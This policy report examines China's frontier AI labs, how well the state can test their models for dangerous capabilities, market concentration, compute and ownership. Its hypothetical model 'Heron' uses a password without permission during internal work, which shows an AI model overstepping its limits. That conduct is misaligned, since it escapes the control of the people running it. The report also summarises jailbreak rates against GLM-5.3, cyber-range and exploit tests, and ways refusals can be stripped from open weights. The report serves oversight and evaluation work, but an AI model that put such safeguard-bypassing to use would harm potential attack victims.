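# China's Frontier AI Labs and the State's Access to Safety Testing

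## China's frontier AI developers and the kinds of access a government can have

A small group of Chinese companies trains general-purpose AI models that trail the best American ones by a few months. The Chinese state has wide powers over these companies and regulates the AI services they offer to the public. It is less clear whether any part of the state can find out what the models are capable of. If one of the companies trained a model able to mount serious cyberattacks, for example, who in the government would know, when, and on what evidence?

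Something close to this happened in August 2026, when Z.ai, a Beijing company, warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders published their tests after the release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, published an assessment on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They published through Anthropic, an American competitor with an interest in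 that result. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The warning came from Z.ai, and the published evidence came from an American agency, an American rival and a private firm. These accounts don't show whether any Chinese official had tested the model, or had heard from Z.ai before the public did.

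### The developers and their distance from the American frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A lab, as people in the field use the word, is a company or a team within one that trains such models. Five Chinese labs are independent developers, meaning that they are not part of a large technology platform:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model shook global stock markets in early 2025. At the end of that year it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI.
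- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models with roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.
- Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 and which makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, whose M3 was among the five busiest models in June 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.
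- StepFun, a Shanghai company that makes the Step models.

The main platform companies, large technology firms with frontier models of their own, are these:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, whose Qwen models developers around the world build on.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, which makes the Hy models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which runs the Doubao assistant.
- Baidu, the search company, which first kept its models closed and now publishes the weights of some of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

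Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, which means the lab publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The best American models are mostly closed. Their developers keep the weights private and sell access through an interface they control.

The newest estimate of the gap comes from Sebastian Raschka, a language-model research engineer. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed index to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work. On 3 December 2026 it was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 93 days had passed since a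 closed model first reached its level. Most of the other open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

Other estimates of the lag are close to four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking skills. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

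All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States, and they leave out any Chinese model whose weights stay private. They also count only public releases, so they omit models that a lab uses internally and has not announced, which are the ones a government would most want to hear about.

Chip supply explains part of the gap. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful training chips to China, according to Stanford HAI. Washington later relaxed its rules for Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing then limited imports to favour its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese labs will therefore probably keep training with less computing power than their American competitors.

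UK AISI treats the lag as time for network defenders to prepare. A Chinese ministry could do the same, since a new American model is a fair forecast of what a Chinese lab will have a few months later. The forecast doesn't show which lab will match the American model first, or whether one already has.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or act outside human control. In July 2026, for example, a joint British and American evaluation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 partly with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it scores points for reaching milestones. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target.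 Kimi K3 never reached this milestone, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The other part was a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the route in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. No one defends this network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route that works. Finishing it therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a foothold, but is much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-guarded bank.

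Testers also run safeguard tests, which measure a model's willingness to help rather than its ability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI recorded how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore do badly on this test even if its answers would not help someone make a pathogen.

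### Depth of access

How much a tester can learn depends on what the lab hands over. Suppose a Chinese lab finishes training a model called Heron in March. Heron can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. The lab has trained it to refuse openly criminal requests and added a filter that blocks suspicious ones before they reach it. In April, while doing routine programming on the lab's network, Heron uses a password without permission. An engineer records this in an incident log.

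A tester with only the ordinary interface types requests as a customer would, and Heron refuses most of them. The tester learns roughly how hard it would be for a member of the public to misuse the model. But a refusal looks the same whether or not Heron could have done the job, so the tester can't set an upper limit on its ability. Refusals also depend heavily on how a request is worded, so one set of requests can be falsely reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks in which it had to build an exploit step by step with software tools.

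If the lab supplies a version of Heron without safeguards, with the filter off and the refusals trained out, the tester can measure what the model is able to do and finds the browser attack. Because Heron is running on the lab's computers, the tester still has to trust the lab that this is the model it plans to release. The lab may also be able to see the test questions, which would bother an intelligence agency more than a university. A model described as "without safeguards" may still have some. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off but left every model's trained-in refusals in place.

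With the weights, the tester can run a private copy and needs nothing further from the lab. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without ever using Z.ai's service. Someone who holds Heron's weights can repeat a test as often as the budget allows, remove the model's refusals, and train it further to see how much more dangerous a hostile user could make it. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so it presented its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The tester can't learn from the weights what happened in April, what the lab's own tests found in March, or that a stronger successor is already in training.

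For that, the tester needs the lab's internal records, which include its test results, incident logs, and notes on training and internal use. An official could learn from them that the lab knew about the browser attack in March and about the password in April. But how complete the records are depends on the people who keep them, and an official who has the records but not the model can't check the lab's measurements. Internal records are therefore useful alongside the weights but are a poor replacement for them.

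### Timing of access

Suppose the lab publishes Heron's weights in July and an agency first tests the model in August. The agency may establish exactly how dangerous Heron is, but copies will already be on private machines in many countries. The developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, ban users, improve the filter or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

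Testing a model before release leaves time to delay the release or ask for changes, but the window can be very short. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint results on 23 July, but working this quickly made their testing less thorough. Because of how the model was hosted at that point, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

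The last option is access during development and internal use, which for Heron means starting in March or earlier. This is the only option that would let an outsider learn about the password while the model was still running on the lab's network. It is also the only one that helps if someone steals the weights in May, or if the lab decides never to release Heron but keeps using it. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. For Heron, even that access would begin in June and miss the first three months.

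### Control, access and the ability to evaluate

Discussions of Chinese AI often conflate control of a company, access to its models and the ability to evaluate them, though a government can have any of these without the others. Control is the power to make the company act, for instance to withdraw a product or replace a manager. The last two sections described access. Evaluation requires skilled staff, computing power, good test sets and results from other models for comparison. CAISI could obtain GLM-5.2 and test it thoroughly, but it had no power over Z.ai. A regulator that had control but no means of testing models could order Heron off the market without knowing that it can attack a browser.

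Once a model's weights are openly released, a government can test it without any legal power over the lab. Every Chinese ministry therefore has the same access to GLM-5.3 that CAISI had. If no ministry can say what such a model is capable of, they lack the skill or the interest to find out. Legal power over the lab matters before the weights are released and for models that stay closed.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an expertise-authority gap in both countries, where the bodies that can test frontier models are not the ones with power over them. It describes responsibility in China as divided among many institutions.

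| Body | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and algorithms, and runs the filing, the registration and safety assessment for public generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans investment and computing infrastructure |
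| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds research and sets science policy |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Polices network security and cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers intelligence and deals with threats to state security |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Follows military uses and military risks |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Represents China in international talks on AI |
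| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes the technical standards behind the filing and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutions in a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |

Asia Society judges that none of these bodies has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. This is an outside judgement about formal mandates, and it is least reliable for the security services and the army, which have their own hackers and could run something like ExploitBench on a downloaded model without telling anyone.

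Beijing's tolerance of open release doesn't show whether officials have tested the models either. The Decoder reported that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, said he was surprised that the government lets companies publish models as strong as Kimi K3, and that he attributed this mostly to officials not seeing the danger. He may be right, but officials who had tested the model and decided the risk was acceptable would also have allowed its release.

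## How concentrated frontier AI development in China is

The nine labs listed above are a tiny fraction of the companies that offer AI to the Chinese public. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed its filing. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examines more than 6,000 registry records running up to November 2025. Very few of these records belong to companies that train frontier models.

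### What the registry counts

Qian sorted the records from two lists by owner, place and purpose. One list covers generative AI services, including models that a company has trained or adapted and products that run on someone else's model. The other, older list covers "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate text, images, audio or video. In April 2025 the research firm Trivium China counted 3,234 deep-synthesis algorithms but only 505 generative AI services in *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. The official total of generative AI services had reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

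A shopping chatbot and a frontier model each count as one entry in these lists, so a company's number of entries is a poor measure of its strength. Trivium found 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, 37 for the games company NetEase and three for DeepSeek. It also found 971 tools labelled "large models", and suspected most were lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama. Local governments inflate the count further by paying companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Qian thinks some entries may reflect the subsidy more than any technical advance.

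The registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and new versions usually don't appear. It excludes military research, overseas services and models that a company uses only internally. The public record therefore shows that DeepSeek has a model but not whether it has trained a stronger one, though the CAC may know more than it publishes.

Qian found that private companies have dominated both the building and the deployment of models since 2023. In Trivium's earlier count, about 22% of the tools belonged to state-affiliated bodies and roughly 78% to private ones, including 0.5% registered by foreign companies. Trivium defined state affiliation broadly, including companies with a state investment fund among their shareholders. It also relied on automated database searches and checked only a sample, so the 22% is approximate. The state bodies mostly build narrow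 tools, such as a legal model for dealings with Southeast Asia or chatbots for hospitals and banks, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds general-purpose models.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of the records. The frontier labs are even more concentrated, with all nine headquartered in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou or Shenzhen.

### How many labs train near the frontier

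In summer 2025, the newsletter Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese labs by the quality and quantity of their open releases. It placed only DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team at the frontier, with Moonshot and Zhipu close behind. ByteDance ranked low, probably because the ranking measured what labs had published rather than their raw ability.

A leaderboard from December 2025 shows a similar pattern. Its users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI listed its 25 highest-scoring open-weight models, and 23 were Chinese. Alibaba had nine, DeepSeek seven, Moonshot and Z.ai three each, and the food-delivery company Meituan one. Stanford HAI counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, but these five labs made all the Chinese models on the list.

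JPMorgan made a similar estimate in February 2026, when it judged that fewer than ten Chinese developers still had the technical ability and capital to compete for the lead, according to Exame's *Setor de IA na China caminha para consolidação, diz JPMorgan* (2026).

Model size gives another rough count. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), using Epoch AI's data, found that only Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba had built models with more than two trillion parameters by October 2026. Four others, DeepSeek, Meituan, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi, had models near or above one trillion, for a total of seven companies. Size is a design choice and only loosely tracks ability, but few companies can afford to train models this large. Adding Xiaomi and Meituan to the nine labs in the previous section gives eleven, a generous count compared with JPMorgan's.

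Some commentators put the number much higher. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Gul includes any firm that maintains its own model family, among them Baichuan, a start-up that had begun to cut its spending on base models two years earlier. His list is a reasonable guide to which companies could surprise people, but it is too broad to measure how many frontier labs China has.

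### Departures and arrivals since 2023

The field was far larger in 2023. That year, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that China did not need a hundred large models. JPMorgan estimates that there were more than 200 developers at the peak. Chinese media and investors called six start-ups the "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI.

Two of the six have since left the race. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training foundation models in mid-2024, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). TechNode dates the public announcement to January 2025, when Lee said the company would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and build smaller, cheaper systems. Baichuan began scaling back at the end of 2024 to focus on healthcare. Staying in the race was expensive. Zhipu lost 2.36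 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax lost about 3.6 billion in the first three quarters.

In March 2025 Lee predicted that the Chinese field would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He expected xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to dominate in the United States. Lee had recently withdrawn his own company from the competition, so he had a reason to think that others would follow.

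Twenty-one months later, Lee's three picks are all still competing, but so are many others. Of the companies he left out, Moonshot makes the best open-weight model in the world, and Z.ai had the highest-ranked one in June 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), five Chinese companies each released a strong model within eight weeks that summer, though ByteDance's was a video generator. Three is much too low a number for the field today, but Lee gave no date, so consolidation could still prove him right.

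He also didn't foresee the newcomers. When Interconnects ranked Xiaomi in the summer of 2025, it doubted whether the company was serious about the frontier. According to Gul, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all text passing through OpenRouter within a year of their first release. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, when it released LongCat 2.0, but an earlier LongCat model was on Stanford HAI's list six months before that. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* counts the game studio miHoYo as a third newcomer, and compares the three to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to train their own language models.

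The leading developers also change quickly. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that MiniMax and Moonshot overtook DeepSeek, the early leader among open models on OpenRouter, in late 2025 and early 2026, before use of newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent grew rapidly. In July 2026 the five most-used models there came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Only DeepSeek and Z.ai were also among the five labs on Stanford HAI's list from December. Part of the difference is that the OpenRouter ranking measures use instead of quality. Even so, an official who drew up a watch list in mid-2025 and never revised it would probably have missed Xiaomi and Meituan.

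### Training compute and money

Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train individual models by counting arithmetic operations. As of October 2026, it put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2×10^25 operations, according to ChinaTalk. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26, a threshold which China's draft export controls adopt from earlier American rules. This measure can make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because many labs use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes any given piece of text. The design reduces the computing power needed without a proportional loss of ability.

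Chips are scarce across China. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's stock of AI chips has the computing power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. The figure could range from 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on how much of the stock is in use at any time.

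Chip scarcity pushes towards concentration because a lab can't train a frontier model with a fraction of the chips it needs. ChinaTalk puts all Chinese training at about 298 million H100-hours a year. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs around 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 2×10^25 operations takes about 14 million H100-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 70 million. The national total would cover roughly 21 of the smaller runs or four of the larger ones.

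In practice, the national total would support far fewer runs, since labs use most of their computing power on experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 12.3% of research computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If final runs get 20% of the national total, that is enough for about four runs of 2×10^25 a year, or not quite one of 10^26. The supply of chips will grow, and labs will find methods that need less computing power. But if runs grow faster than the supply, some of the eleven labs will have to drop out, merge or settle for smaller models.

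Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese start-ups in particular. Among the independent developers, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the two Chinese companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

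Capital is also unevenly spread, although the independent developers have raised a lot of it. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), and by August 2026 it was seeking the same amount again, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors he wanted to spend the money within half a year. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. Yet Alibaba and Tencent together invested about 120 billion yuan in AI in a single quarter, more than DeepSeek's two rounds combined would raise. The platform companies can draw on profits from shopping, games and advertising, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have combined annual revenue of only about $2 billion and must keep raising money. Tencent has also invested in several of the start-ups, according to corporate filings reviewed by WireScreen (2026),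 so they are not fully separate from their larger rivals.

Open weights, however, make it easier for newcomers to compete. Most of a lab's computing bill goes on finding out what works, and a newcomer can skip some of that by studying models that others have published. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, for example, is public. Xiaomi and Meituan could combine this knowledge with money from phones and food delivery. Meituan also trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, so a new entrant doesn't necessarily need Nvidia's. But Chinese chips are in short supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

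Free models can also lead a company to stop training its own. 01.AI now builds business software mainly on DeepSeek's models, and the smaller developer Skywork has switched from pre-training to adapting other labs' work. Open weights have clearly multiplied the number of AI services in China, but their effect on the number of frontier labs is harder to judge. I expect it is much smaller than the registry suggests.

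### The effective number of developers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of companies, meaning how many equal-sized companies would produce the same score.

Shares of training compute would be the best measure of concentration, but no public breakdown exists for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far. ChinaTalk's national estimate assumes five major labs and ten mid-tier ones, so it can't show how the chips are divided.

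Usage data are the next best measure of concentration. The market research firm IDC counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, on China's public clouds. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, handled 49% of them, Alibaba Cloud 27% and Baidu 17%, according to Yicai Global (2025). The squares of these shares add up to 0.342, and the remaining 7% adds at most 0.005, if it all belongs to one company, so the effective number of companies is about 2.9. Volcano Engine's share for the full year was almost the same, at 49.5%, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*.

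These are shares of hosting, however, and a host may not have developed the models it runs. Volcano Engine's share includes other companies' models that run on its servers but excludes ByteDance's own use of AI in Doubao and Douyin, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?*. The shares also exclude models that businesses and government offices run privately, and IDC considers that market far more fragmented, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026).

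Revenue shares for the same six months are very different. Alibaba took 35.8% of AI cloud revenue, Volcano Engine 14.8%, Huawei 13.1% and Tencent 7%, according to gmt8press' *China's AI cloud market, Aliyun accounts for 35.8%, ranking first* (2025). If none of the remaining companies is larger than Tencent, the effective number is between 5.2 and 5.8. These figures include revenue from renting out computing infrastructure, so they may be slightly closer to a measure of who holds the chips.

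Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five US developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents (28% of the five developers' total), Google DeepMind 1.58 million (26%), Anthropic 1.19 million (19%), Meta 1.00 million (16%) and SpaceXAI 0.62 million (10%). The index is 0.222 and the effective number is 4.5.

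| Series | What the shares count | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, public-cloud tokens, first half of 2025 | Hosting platforms | 0.34–0.35 | 2.9 |
| China, AI cloud revenue, first half of 2025 | Cloud companies | 0.17–0.19 | 5.2–5.8 |
| United States, compute in use, December 2025 | Five largest developers | 0.22 | 4.5 |

The American figure depends heavily on which companies count as frontier developers. Gul regards the American frontier as a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Counting only those three lowers the effective number to 2.9, the same as for Chinese cloud tokens.

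### Compared with the United States

Frontier AI development is less concentrated in China than in the United States, measured by the number of labs near the frontier. China has seven to eleven, depending on how strict the count is, while the United States has three to five. Lee expected China to be more concentrated, with three labs surviving there and four in the United States.

A few Chinese companies are far ahead in everyday use. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to TechNode (2026). It is uncertain whether the Chinese market is more concentrated than the American one, because the American series above measures chips and the Chinese ones measure tokens and revenue.

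It is also unclear how training compute compares, but the leading US companies appear to have more compute in total. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together were using about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China. Even a Chinese company that controlled a third of the national stock would have less than Anthropic.

The number of capable labs matters more than market share to a government that wants to know about dangerous models. Monthly users of Moonshot's Kimi assistant fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025. An official who judged labs by their popularity in China could easily have stopped watching Moonshot less than a year before it released Kimi K3.

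## Who owns and finances the Chinese labs

None of the five independent developers began as a state company, but at least four have since received government investment. Shareholders can get information about a company that the public can't, so these stakes are one way for Chinese officials to find out what a lab is building. How much they learn depends on which company in the lab's corporate group they invested in and what rights came with the shares.

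### Reading a Chinese ownership figure

Most of the developers started out with two corporate layers. The upper layer is a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, in which the founders and venture investors hold their shares. The lower layer is the Chinese operating company, which employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue. China's corporate registry covers only the operating company, which is also where government bodies usually hold their shares. A Chinese filing can therefore show the state's stake in detail but omit most of the venture capital.

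The social media company Weibo is an extreme example. China restricts foreign investment in internet services, so a Chinese company called Weimeng holds Weibo's main licences. According to a stock exchange document, Weibo's *History and Corporate Structure*, four employees own 99% of Weimeng on paper and a state-linked company owns the other 1%. Contracts give the employees' votes and nearly all of the economic benefits to Weibo's Cayman company, whose largest shareholders in 2021 were the internet company Sina and Alibaba. Someone who read only the Chinese register would think four employees owned most of the business.

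A reported percentage can be a direct stake, which appears on the company's own share register, or a look-through stake, which an analyst calculates by tracing the money through funds and partnerships and multiplying the percentages at each step. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed a look-through stake in DeepSeek in July 2026. Its subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund, about 1.4% of the total, and the fund had acquired 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives Korrun 0.0114% of DeepSeek, the figure in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything, so its investors' filings are some of the best public evidence about it.

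A voting stake is the share of votes a holder can cast, and it can differ greatly from the holder's economic stake. At MiniMax, for example, the founder has less than a quarter of the shares but most of the votes.

### The five independent developers

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces the ownership of all five companies as of 6 August 2026.

| Developer | Founders | Government bodies | Platform companies and affiliates |
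|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% (look-through) | 0.28%, held directly | Tencent |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1% (look-through) | Tencent, Alibaba |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 99% on an outdated register | Shanghai state vehicles and others, size unknown | Tencent |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
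| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the MiniMax figures cover the whole listed group, while those for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun cover each lab's Chinese operating company.

StepFun's 99% is the least informative number in the table. The register predates April 2026, when StepFun unwound its Cayman structure, and Jiang's holding was probably a formality like that of Weibo's four employees. Investment vehicles of the Shanghai city and district governments had already put money into the group. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the change, who said that StepFun preferred a Chinese structure because it was heavily backed by state capital. Its next round raised $2.5 billion and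 brought in the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the Hong Kong government's investment company also appeared among its shareholders, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* (2026). StepFun could well have the largest state stake of the five.

### Moonshot's eighteen government investors

Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, and none is a government body. Yang holds 51.8%, two investment partnerships hold 11.8% and 4.0%, and Tencent has a stake through an investment vehicle. The other nine are individuals and partnerships.

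WireScreen traced each of these shareholders to its own investors and found more than thirty ultimate owners, 18 of which were government bodies. For example, if a city government had supplied half the money in the 11.8% partnership, it would have a look-through stake of 5.9% in Moonshot, but its name would not appear on Moonshot's register.

The largest of the 18 holders is the national pension fund, with 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, the central government's asset agency 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1% and Shanghai's asset agency 0.8%. Thirteen smaller holders share the remaining 4.9%. The total of 18.1% leaves out state-linked insurers, which have another 1.8%. WireScreen records state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately and does not add them to the total.

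Investors in a fund normally leave the voting to its manager, and a pension fund and a district asset office have little reason to coordinate, so the investors behind the 18.1% are unlikely to vote as a bloc. They get a share of any profit and whatever information about Moonshot the manager chooses to give them, which is unlikely to include test results.

The figure also covers only the Beijing company, not the whole group. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot between the mid-teens and 36%, and Moonshot has never confirmed a number. Investors' stakes should become clearer soon. By November, Moonshot was close to dissolving its Cayman holding company, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. It is buying back the investors' shares so they can reinvest the money in the Chinese company. Once those investors appear on the Beijing register, both Yang's 51.8% and the government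 bodies' 18.1% should shrink, even if neither has sold anything.

### DeepSeek's single outside vote

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan, 20 billion of it from Liang. Nearly all of the outside investors had to invest through a partnership he manages. They receive financial information and priority in later rounds but have no vote and can't sell for five years, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*.

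The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025. It invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. WireScreen puts the fund's stake at 0.28% and says that, under the reported terms, it is the only outside stake with voting rights.

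CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) argues that the fund's vote gives the state a direct say over DeepSeek's future models, licensing and foreign deals. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The article describes direct equity, voting rights and freedom to sell, but a 0.28% holder can't win or block an ordinary vote against a founder with more than 80%. The stake would matter much more if it came with a board seat, a veto or a right to inspect internal records, and an unpublished shareholder agreement could include any of these. Because the fund holds its shares directly, its managers can also ask DeepSeek questions more easily, though the company might not answer.

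State-backed investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, about twice what DeepSeek had been seeking in August, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The state-backed share was therefore roughly 28 billion yuan, enough for a stake of about 4.6%. The two rounds raised more than 150 billion yuan in total, more than Alibaba and Tencent together invested in AI in the quarter described earlier.

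The new investors hold their stakes through a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. A company 99% owned by Liang runs the partnership and controls its vote, so the investors' votes did not grow in proportion to their stakes. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that China Mobile, a state telecoms operator, supplied 7.65% of the partnership's capital. That gives it an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek, several times the national fund's share. Liang's own stake has fallen to about 67.4%.

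### Tencent and Alibaba as investors in their rivals

Tencent has invested in all five independent developers and Alibaba in three, while both companies build competing models. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's funding rounds. Tencent founders Pony Ma and Xu Chenye also had personal look-through stakes in DeepSeek of 1.7% and 1.0% in August. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) tracked 12 labs, including some that had stopped competing, and found that Alibaba had backed five of them. Alibaba later absorbed the model and infrastructure teams of one of the five, 01.AI.

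The nine labs are therefore not entirely separate, but it is hard to say how closely they are connected. Tencent has no vote at DeepSeek, and Alibaba, with 12.6% of MiniMax, can't outvote Yan. The investments probably give the two companies business ties and some advance knowledge of products, but not the power to direct research. This means a state official with good contacts at Tencent would have a weak connection to every independent developer.

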